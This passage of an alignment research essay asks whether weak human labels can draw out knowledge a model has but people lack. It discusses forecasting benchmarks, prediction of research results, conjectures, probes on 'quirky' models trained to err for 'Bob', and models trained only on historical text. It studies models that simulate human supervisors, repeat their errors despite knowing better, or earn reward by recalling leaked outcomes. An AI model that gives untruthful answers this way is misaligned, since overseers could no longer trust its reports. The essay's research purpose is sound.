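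The comparison is harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. Entrants see the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, but these tests use the price on the due date. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. An entrant could therefore improve on the price they saw and still count as losing to the market. Even so, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries score no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

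The benchmark's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price, little better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. Giving them the price raises their score to 68.1, but copying the price would score 70.9.

In the crowd-label experiment, the market price must therefore not appear in the prompt or in the news articles. When the 2023 experiment added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, PGR fell to almost zero. A student that saw the price could likewise repeat it instead of giving its own forecast. News stories often quote market prices, so keeping them out takes care. Levy found the exact price or something close to it in 8 of 1,024 summaries.

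### How many questions would show a small difference?

If AI and the best people forecast about equally well, there is little gap between them to recover. When the ceiling is barely better than the crowd, a small error in any of the scores can change PGR a lot. For example, if the crowd scores 0.100 and the ceiling scores 0.098, an error of 0.002 in the student's score moves PGR by 1, which is the difference between recovering none of the gap and all of it.

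More questions reduce the error only slowly. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that telling a good 70% forecast from a bad 60% one takes many questions, because each event either happens or doesn't. If the real chance is 70%, the 60% forecast still gets the better Brier score 30% of the time, when the event doesn't happen. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 660 such questions.

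For forecasts in general, the number of questions is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

where δ is the true difference between two forecasters' average Brier scores and σ is how much the difference varies from question to question. The constants give an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The interval that Dominus gives for the superforecasters' lead over the market, from 0.0016 to 0.0354 on 57 questions, implies a σ of about 0.065.

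| True difference in average Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | 83 |
| 0.010 | 330 |
| 0.005 | 1,300 |
| 0.002 | 8,300 |

By the same formula, the 57 market questions that the superforecasters answered are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.024 or larger, so a finding of parity does not rule out a real lead for either side.

The crowd-label experiment has to detect the gap between the crowd and the ceiling, and also distinguish a student that closed most of that gap from one that closed little of it. Distinguishing a PGR of 0.85 from one of 0.10 means detecting a difference three-quarters the size of the gap. This takes about 590 questions if the ceiling beats the crowd by 0.010, and about 14,700 if the margin is 0.002.

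These figures are rough. Two copies of the same model would probably give more similar forecasts than the superforecasters and the market did, which would make σ smaller and reduce the number of questions needed. Overlap between questions would increase that number, since ten questions about one war provide much less evidence than ten about unrelated events.

A few thousand questions is a realistic number. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 good questions in under a week, and other agents resolved them about three months later with an error rate of roughly 5%. But people would still have to forecast these questions to supply the weak labels. Professional forecasters are expensive, so prediction markets, whose questions already have prices, are a more practical source.

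Another option is to use a weaker crowd. In ForecastBench's 2024 comparison, as Lee and colleagues report it, the public's median forecast scored 0.121 and the superforecasters' 0.096. At the σ above, about 50 questions would be enough to detect that gap. Training a student on the public's forecasts could show whether it copies the particular people who labelled its data. But a student that outperformed them might only be imitating better human forecasters, whose reasoning is widely available on the web. Models may outperform the best people by wider margins in other areas, such as predicting research results, or predicting weather, where they learn from measurements rather than human writing.

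### Does chance limit everyone to near-human accuracy?

The gap may never become large. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chance limits how well anyone can forecast events such as elections, and that trained people are already close to that limit. If so, the (f − p)² term in the best human forecasters' Brier score would already be small, and most of the score would come from p(1 − p).

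If crowd forecasts are already close to the best possible, forecasting is a poor test of elicitation. Suppose the crowd's probabilities are typically off by five percentage points. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would improve on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025, and detecting that improvement would take about 2,600 questions for events with a 70% chance. The student model and the ceiling model would both score close to the crowd, whether the optimistic or the pessimistic reading is true of superhuman knowledge in general.

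Forecast accuracy certainly has some limit, but the evidence that people have reached it is weak. Nobody can measure the limit directly, because each event, such as an election, happens only once. On the 57 market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100 (lower is better), so better forecasts than the market's were probably possible. The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Ten more days of news improved the market's score by about 0.008, and a system that found or understood the relevant facts sooner could gain a similar advantage over everyone else.

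The Metaculus bots improved rapidly and then came almost exactly level with the professionals. Their scores fit equally well with a limit near human level and with bots that are about to move ahead, and two seasons of scores near zero are too few to decide between these readings. A clear and lasting lead for the bots would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

### Leakage in back-tests

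Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often use a back-test, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened as if they had not. A back-test is reliable only if the model has seen no information about the outcome. Karger and colleagues warn that a model's stated knowledge cutoff is usually an estimate, and that training after the main pretraining run may add later facts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also cautions that resolved questions may appear in pretraining data.

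Search tools can leak answers as well. According to Lee and colleagues, some early claims that AI forecasts almost as well as superforecasters relied on events from before the model's cutoff or on search results that included articles published after the event. Restricting searches by date helps, but it's hard to be sure that every page is as old as it appears. Levy's Wikipedia tool avoids part of the problem by supplying only versions of an article from before the question's date.

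In the crowd-label experiment, a student whose pretraining data included the outcomes would beat the crowd, and its score would look like superhuman forecasting elicited by weak labels. Live questions remove this risk from the final test but not from training. If the outcomes of the training questions are already in the pretraining data, the copy trained on outcomes can earn its reward by recalling them and may never learn to forecast.

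Leakage could also be useful if researchers introduced it on purpose. They could fine-tune a model whose training data includes the outcomes of past events on forecasts that people made beforehand, then ask it whether other past events took place. The people's forecasts would have a Brier score of around 0.1, while a model that reported the outcomes in its training data would score close to 0, so a few dozen questions would be enough to tell the two apart. The prompt would have to ask clearly for what happened, because copying the crowd would be correct if the task were to reproduce a forecast made before the event. Since these answers are already written down, success would not show that people can elicit knowledge that no person has. But if the model gave the crowd's old forecasts despite having been trained on the outcomes, that would be direct evidence that training on human labels can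 produce a human simulator.

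## Results of experiments and proofs that nobody yet knows

Forecasts of world events depend heavily on luck, and the best AI forecasters are only about level with the best people. Predicting unpublished research results is a better test. Chance has less effect on which of two training methods scores higher on a set of benchmarks than on whether a central bank cuts interest rates, and it has no effect on whether a conjecture is true. In some studies, models also predicted results much more accurately than experts did. Researchers can get an answer as soon as they can afford to run the experiment.

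The test needs far fewer questions when the gap between experts and the strong ceiling is wide. Suppose experts answer 63% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 81%. A student with a PGR of 0.10 would score about 65%, and one with a PGR of 0.85 would score about 78%. Telling these apart takes about 170 questions, compared with 590 or more in the forecasting examples.

### Predicting neuroscience results

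*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports similar percentages on a test called BrainBench. The test used 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each one, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "increases" to "decreases". The task was to pick the real abstract.

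The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds a text:

PPL = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

Here t is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

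The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for expertise on the question were counted. But the neuroscientists worked alone, and a majority vote of nine such experts would be right about 80% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The models' lead over the pooled opinion of the field is therefore probably smaller than 18 points.

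The difficulty of questions for a model had a correlation of only 0.15 with their difficulty for the experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. A human simulator should struggle with the same questions as people, so the models were evidently not reproducing what experts would have guessed.

The models don't seem to have earned their scores by recalling the published abstracts either. They did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online beforehand. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience literature that excluded the test articles and all preprints, and it too beat the experts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, so the skill may have little in common with how a scientist reads a paper.

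These models learned from papers that reported the results of earlier experiments, not from correct answers to the task or experts' guesses. BrainBench therefore supports the optimistic premise that models represent things experts can't predict, but it doesn't test whether experts' labels could elicit that knowledge. A pessimist can add that people had recorded all the results the models learned from. The answer key also relies on the journal's published findings, some of which won't replicate.

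Models tuned for conversation did significantly worse than the same models without that tuning, which is less encouraging for optimists. Luo and colleagues suspect that the tuning interferes with scientific inference. If the tuned models' mistakes also turned out to be more like the experts', that would be a sign of human simulation.

### Predicting which research idea works better

Jiaxin Wen, who also led the work on Internal Coherence Maximization, has studied a task closer to a researcher's daily decisions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two AI research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer was the idea that won on more of the benchmarks in a conference paper's experiments. The study left out pairs with ties or fewer than three benchmarks.

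The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas labelled with their true outcomes, and let it consult papers published before June 2024, when its training data ended. The test had 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea came after that date. Accuracy rose from about 52% before fine-tuning to 77% after. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, so much of the gain depended on capabilities the model had before fine-tuning.

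Wen and colleagues describe the rise as elicitation, but 6,000 correct labels could also have taught GPT-4.1 something new. Its score of 52% before training could understate its existing knowledge. The test gave each model every pair in both orders and counted a prediction as wrong if it changed with the order, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

For a human baseline, 25 researchers predicted the outcomes of 45 pairs from their own areas of natural language processing, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). A stricter baseline, which used only the person who turned out to be best on each topic, got 27 right. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the claim that the system beats experts is plausible but uncertain.

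Another test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, so getting answers quickly takes a lot of work unless somebody is running the experiments anyway.

The task can help separate the two readings because some of the experts' mistakes were predictable. They often chose mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, a mistake the fine-tuned system mostly avoided. A student model trained on the experts' guesses should choose those ideas if it simulates experts, and reject them if it reports better information of its own.

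But this model learned from true outcomes, so it could at most supply the strong ceiling. The same is true of the 8-billion-parameter models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which were trained on pairs from a set of 11,488, also labelled with measured results. Wen has suggested in a forum comment that automated researchers could practise on superhuman tasks whose answers are available, such as predicting research results.

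### Does scientific reasoning carry over to forecasting?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in a much larger study, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, across eight disciplines, and used them to ask models whether an advance would happen, which of four approaches would make it possible, and when it would appear. They also asked models to propose their own approach.

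Six models answered the questions without training on the task. The best, GPT-5.4, chose the right approach 79% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. But on the yes-or-no questions, all six scored close to 50%, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models also tended to predict advances later than they happened.

Some of the advances came before a model's training cutoff, so the model could have read about them. The table gives accuracy in per cent on advances from before and after the cutoff, for the four models that have both.

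| Model | Yes or no, before cutoff | Yes or no, after cutoff | Choice of approach, before cutoff | Choice of approach, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 83.0 | 79.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 76.2 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.6 | 52.6 | 49.7 | 46.6 |

Choosing the approach was slightly harder for advances published after the models' training data cutoff, as expected. On the yes-or-no questions, the models scored at chance even for advances published before the cutoff, so the difficulty isn't only that the answers lie in the future. The models may never have read the papers, or they may have read them and failed to use what they learned.

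The wording is probably part of the problem. One question was whether anyone would show, by December 2025, that a certain kind of opioid drug strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4's answer was no, partly because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. The answer depended on what scientists chose to study as well as on how the drug works. A question about what an experiment would find if someone ran it is a better test of scientific knowledge.

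Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and the model answered 52.5% correctly. For the choice of approach, the scores were 67% and 40%. But GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, did far worse than GPT-5.4 on the full set. The people took part after many of the advances had happened, so even though they skipped any they recognized, they could still have known how the field had developed.

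The study shows that asking a model is often not enough to get a good scientific forecast. The study is weaker evidence that the models lack the knowledge, because nobody fine-tuned them, and GPT-4.1 also seemed very bad at comparing research ideas until Wen and colleagues trained it.

### TASTE and the limits of human answer keys

Many research questions have no measured outcome to check answers against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

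The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence, and that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Scores from other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, agreed with the preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were within the range expected from guessing.

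The benchmark can't show that a model has knowledge people lack, because the labels are human judgements. If a model always picked the proposal that would lead to better research, and the researchers' labels were right 80% of the time, the model would score 80%, while a perfect simulator of the researchers would score 100%. The researchers also formed their opinions fairly quickly. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal.

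The result bears on one pessimistic premise, that future models will easily predict human judgements, because these models predicted them poorly. When Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, some models improved and others didn't, and the models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. But putting some examples in a prompt is a weak test of how well a model can imitate human judgements. Fine-tuning on thousands of judgements could make a model much better at it.

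*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit as *TASTE*. It labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals with conference reviewers' scores for soundness. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test that ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. Nobody knows the citations in advance, but they still measure what other researchers find useful, so a good simulator of researchers could predict them.

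### The missing arm

None of these four studies trained a model on experts' guesses, so none of them tested weak supervision.

| Study | What the model learned the task from | Source of the correct answers | Model's score (%) | People's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Scientific text only | Published results | 81.4 | 63.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | True outcomes | Benchmark results | 64.4 | 48.9 |
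| Wu and colleagues, yes-or-no questions | No training on the task | Published results | 52.5 | 73.0 |
| Baig and colleagues | No training on the task | Researchers' preferences | 60 | 77 |

The study by Wen and colleagues needs the fewest additions. As in the experiment with crowd forecasts, one copy of the student model would learn from experts' predictions and another from the true outcomes. A third would learn from true outcomes with enough labels flipped at random to match the experts' accuracy. Researchers would test all three on newer pairs, focusing on pairs that most experts got wrong.

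The third copy shows how much harm the number of wrong labels does by itself. If this copy did much better than the student, the pattern in the experts' mistakes would be limiting the student's performance, as the pessimistic reading predicts.

At the original study's pace and pay, experts would need about 900 hours and roughly $33,000 to make one prediction for each of 6,000 pairs. The larger problem is that the experts' majority vote was right on only 49% of the pairs they judged. Labels this close to chance give almost no information about which idea is better, so a student trained on them could fail even if the optimistic reading is correct. The experiment needs questions that experts answer clearly better than chance but still often get wrong.

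BrainBench is a good candidate, and Luo and colleagues have already published the experts' answers. Researchers could fine-tune a model on their answers to half of the 200 questions, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves. They would have to use the older models, since newer ones were probably trained on the articles, but models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. The ceiling should be the higher of the scores from fine-tuning on correct answers and from perplexity. A hundred labels might be too few to change a model's behaviour reliably, but the experiment would be cheap enough to try.

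### Famous conjectures

In mathematics, answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. In 2026, AI helped settle several famous problems, and a computer has checked some of the proofs line by line. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, describes how Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and released Lean code for checking it. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, that proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. A proof checker can work through all of it, although no person could.

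Both a model and mathematicians can estimate the probability that a conjecture is true before a proof appears. The proof then shows whose estimate was closer. Whether a conjecture is true doesn't depend on chance, so a Brier score (the squared error of a forecast) reflects only the forecaster's error.

The invariant subspace problem shows how this would work. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) begins with the finite-dimensional case, where every linear transformation of a complex space maps some line into itself. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. The open question was whether every operator on such a space that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor must map some closed subspace, other than the zero vector alone or the whole space, into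 itself.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample found by a Claude model, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the computer proof, ran it through three separate checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The last check matters because mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer is no for the broader class of Banach spaces, and a proof of the wrong statement would be useless as an answer key.

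Suppose that before December a model gave "yes" a probability of 30%, and that specialists averaged 65%. If the answer is "no", the model's Brier score would be 0.09 and the specialists' 0.42. To test weak supervision, the model would first have to learn from mathematicians' probabilities for other conjectures. An optimist might then give a 40% chance that it would favor "no" on this one when the specialists favored "yes", and a pessimist 10%, allowing for chance. If it did, the likelihood ratio would be 4, which would move someone from even odds to 80% for the optimistic reading. These numbers are invented, but they show that a single conjecture can't settle much.

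The specialists' average is also invented, because nobody seems to have polled them. The public record consists mostly of attempted proofs, and several pointed the wrong way:

- In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes. The Aperiodical (2013) reported soon afterwards that they had found a problem and withdrawn the claim.
- In 2023, Enflo (2023), in *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces*, also claimed that the answer was yes, although Enflo had built one of the Banach space counterexamples.
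- Charles Neville made the same claim in another 2023 preprint, as Go Check Yourself notes.

This is a poor measure of opinion, since a specialist who only suspected that the answer was no had nothing to publish. It is too late for an unbiased poll on this problem, but researchers can still get a prediction from a model whose training ended before 2 December, provided it has no web access. They should use another company's model, because Anthropic had the proof before it was public.

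It would help to also ask the model what most specialists believe. A human simulator should give the same probability for both questions.

Conjectures that mathematicians were right about are much less useful. Improbable Research (2012) quotes the mathematician Ricardo Pérez Marco on the "overwhelming opinion in favor" of the Riemann hypothesis. Under either reading, we would expect a model to say the hypothesis is true, so a correct answer would barely change the odds. The Jacobian conjecture is a better case. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a conjecture as something mathematicians believe but haven't proved, and this one was false. If the prevailing view is right about four conjectures in five, only ten of 50 settled conjectures would clearly separate the readings. Experiments can supply far more questions than famous conjectures can.

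### Answers worked out at length

A model can also answer by working on the problem for hours, a skill that reinforcement learning greatly improves. If it finds a proof, its answer no longer shows what it knew at the start, and there may have been nothing to elicit. Training on mathematicians' opinions would hardly matter either, because even a model that had learned to repeat the consensus could abandon it after finding a counterexample. It would then look like a model that had always reported its own beliefs.

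A checked proof also lets people accept a theorem without trusting the model, which removes the difficulty that makes elicitation important. Pessimists are concerned about cases where a model has good evidence for an answer but can't give people anything they can check.

Immediate answers have the opposite weakness. A model that has never worked on a conjecture may have no information beyond what mathematicians have written, in which case it would repeat their view whether the optimistic or the pessimistic reading is correct.

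Researchers could therefore record the model's probability immediately, after fixed amounts of work, and when it stops. The most useful answers would come after it has gathered evidence but before it has a proof. Claude was in roughly this position in August, when it tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the attempt failed but showed that the hypothesis holds for a larger share of the relevant numbers than anyone had proved before. If mathematicians were wrong about a conjecture, partial results like this could point away from their consensus. The optimistic and pessimistic readings would then imply different answers about whether a student model trained on mathematicians' opinions would report that evidence.

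## Questions on which most people are wrong

Famous conjectures that specialists misjudge are rare, but people hold many other beliefs that later evidence has refuted. Researchers can ask a model about these beliefs without waiting for a proof or an election.

Most questions are useless for this purpose, because a truthful model and a human simulator give the same answer wherever people are right. Only a mistaken consensus separates them:

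| | People are right | People are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful model | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Human simulator | Correct answer | Popular wrong answer |

The score should therefore leave out every question on which people are right. For yes-or-no questions, a simple version is:

disagreement score = (correct answers where the consensus is wrong) / (questions where the consensus is wrong)

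On questions that most people get wrong, a model that always gives the true answer has a disagreement score of 1, one that always gives the popular answer scores 0, and guessing scores about 0.5. Suppose most people are wrong on 40 of 200 questions. One student model gets 150 of the other 160 right but only 8 of the 40. A second gets 128 of the 160 and 30 of the 40. Both have an overall accuracy of 79%, but their disagreement scores are 0.20 and 0.75. With 40 questions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell these two students apart.

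A low score counts against the student only if a copy of the model trained on correct labels does clearly better.

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a 2021 dataset, is an obvious source of such questions because it targets common misconceptions that language models tend to repeat. A correct answer is weak evidence of truthfulness, because the training text contains the correction as well as the mistake. Whoever wrote the answer key had to know the truth, and somebody has nearly always published a correction to a common misconception. A model that simulates a well-informed person would do as well as one that reports its own best estimate. The high accuracy of Internal Coherence Maximization on this dataset therefore fits both readings.

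A wrong answer can be more informative, if the student repeats a myth from its labels that the copy trained on correct labels rejects.

The prompt may affect which kind of person a model simulates. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. One prompt contained only the question and a proposed answer. Another added an instruction to take questions literally and avoid common myths, and a third attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received that instruction. The probes were more accurate with the second and third prompts than with the first.

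Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe detecting knowledge would not depend on such wording. But the instruction may also have removed a real ambiguity, since a question about a superstition could be read as a question about what believers expect to happen. The prompts had a less consistent effect on other models.

### Probes that follow a character's opinion

The clearest experiment in the same paper involved telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone supposedly copies, and the researchers chose at random whether she thought each review was positive or negative. They then tried three unsupervised methods: contrast-consistent search (CCS); principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most; and a standard method for sorting data into two clusters.

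Without Alice in the prompt, the unsupervised methods separated positive from negative reviews well. With Alice's opinion added, they predicted that opinion accurately but classified the reviews badly, because they had picked up the opinion as the more prominent feature. A probe trained on correct labels continued to work, so the activations still contained the right answer.

That feature could be unrelated to anyone's opinion. When Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Two of the methods sorted the prompts by their last word, and CCS often did too.

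The experiment with Alice is weaker evidence of human simulation than it first appears. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in each prompt, once as Alice's opinion and once as the label to be judged. The probe may only have detected whether the two words matched.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Alice sorted several example texts by topic and got them all right except those about companies, which she deliberately mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on the final text. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but when the final text was about a company, almost half of them predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The other two methods stayed accurate.

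### Models trained to err in one context

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained the mistakes into the models instead of writing them into the prompt. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. People might make some of Bob's errors, such as assuming that the largest city in a region is its capital.

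Mallen and colleagues trained probes with correct labels on prompts that mentioned Alice, then applied them to prompts that mentioned Bob. A probe could have learned to detect either the correct answer or what the model was about to output, since the two are the same in Alice's prompts. To distinguish them, the team scored some of the probes only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, as the disagreement score does. Probes on the network's middle layers usually matched the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

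The best method recovered 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder version, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Their score was the chance of ranking a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Recovery was larger with more capable models.

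Unsupervised probes did worse, and giving them all the unlabelled questions instead of only the easy ones made them worse still. CCS and a method based on PCA each recovered 54% of the gap with only the easy questions, but 15% and 36% respectively with all of them. This is a bad sign for unsupervised elicitation, whose main attraction is that it can use questions nobody can label.

The results support the optimistic premise that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But they only separate truth from the model's output, not from human belief. People knew the answers in all 12 datasets, so a probe that tracked informed human opinion would have scored just as well.

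Fine-tuning on the mistaken beliefs of another era can also leave much of a model's knowledge intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from the past. For each one, they collected 120 false claims the character would probably have believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether".

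A truth probe scored these claims on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the claims' average score by only 0.05, even though the model played the parts convincingly. When somebody challenged one of the claims, the model defended it 14% of the time.

A more intensive method trained the model on each character's worldview and on self-descriptions written in character. It raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. Mistaken training data can therefore affect more than a model's wording if the training is intensive enough. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true.

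### How prominent does a distraction have to be?

Canavan and colleagues added three distractions to their pairs of school maths solutions, and the most harmful was a character's opinion. The other two changed the style of one randomly chosen solution.

| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one of the solutions | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
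| One solution has unusual punctuation | Under 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Under 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suspect that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Agreement is also the closest of these features to what worries pessimists, because it involves a person's opinion about the answer. But stating that opinion in the prompt is an extreme case, as was the 2023 experiment that added the supervisor's verdict.

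Naming the desired concept in plain English was not enough to select it. In the test with political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, every method tracked political leaning when the prompt asked for it, and all except combinations of PCA probes still did so when the prompt asked about factual correctness. When the prompt asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness.

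For the test of confidence, which mixed maths solutions with political claims, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give the maths solutions very high or very low truth scores and put the political claims in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ · Var(G) / Var(X)

where Var(G) is the variance of the truth scores on maths and Var(X) is the variance in an equal mixture of maths and politics. Suppose both sets of scores average 0, with a variance of 9 on maths and 1 on politics. The mixture then has a variance of 5, and relative confidence is 0.9. If the two variances are equal, it is 0.5.

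Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. Bootstrapping, which feeds a model's predictions back into its prompt, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods learned to tell maths from politics.

A set made up entirely of popular misconceptions would be lopsided, because every statement in it would be false. Encouragingly, CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect maths solutions did about as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better. But they did much worse when trained only on correct solutions.

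None of these tests involved weak-to-strong fine-tuning, though Canavan and colleagues note that its confidence losses resemble the unsupervised techniques that failed. Researchers could test this method by training a student on the same political statements, labelled by people who judge claims by their politics, and scoring it on the statements those people got wrong. The fact-checkers' verdicts used for scoring would still be human judgements that might be in the student's training data, so this test would show only whether it copied its particular supervisors.

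### Models trained only on old text

A better test needs a mistake whose correction the model cannot have read. In 1930, most geologists rejected continental drift, which Alfred Wegener had proposed in 1912. A model trained only on text up to 1930 could have read Wegener's evidence and the objections to it, but not the discoveries that later changed geologists' minds. Researchers could then train it on experts' verdicts from journals of that time and use later evidence to check whether it repeated their mistakes.

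In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained models from scratch on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, the largest of its kind that they knew of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present a smaller one called TypewriterLM and compare it with four others:

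| Model | Parameters (billions) | Latest intended text | Easy school science questions (%) | Earlier events recalled (%) | Later events leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 | 1930 | 55.8 | 34.5 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 43.3 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 36.7 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 | 1875 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 | 1899 | 33.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

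A modern model with 4 billion parameters gets 77.4% of the science questions, which are multiple-choice, right. A model counted as recalling an earlier event only if it gave the correct year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The leakage column requires only the detail, so it is a more sensitive measure.

Other models cover different languages and dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It reports that the Ranke-4B family has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and was trained on 80 billion tokens. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese and distinguishes such models from MonadGPT, a modern model fine-tuned on historical text, which has no real cutoff. Other groups have trained models for financial research with yearly cutoffs as late as 2024, which could help in studying more recent expert mistakes.

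### What researchers have asked these models

Most of the questions so far have tested whether the cutoff works and how capable the models are. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found a similar rise for models with other cutoffs, while surprise stayed roughly flat for a modern Llama model.

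Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn Python, a programming language created decades later. Each prompt contained example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The successful programs were all either very simple or small edits of the examples. In one case, talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a small extension beyond the training text, and the examples supplied most of what talkie needed.

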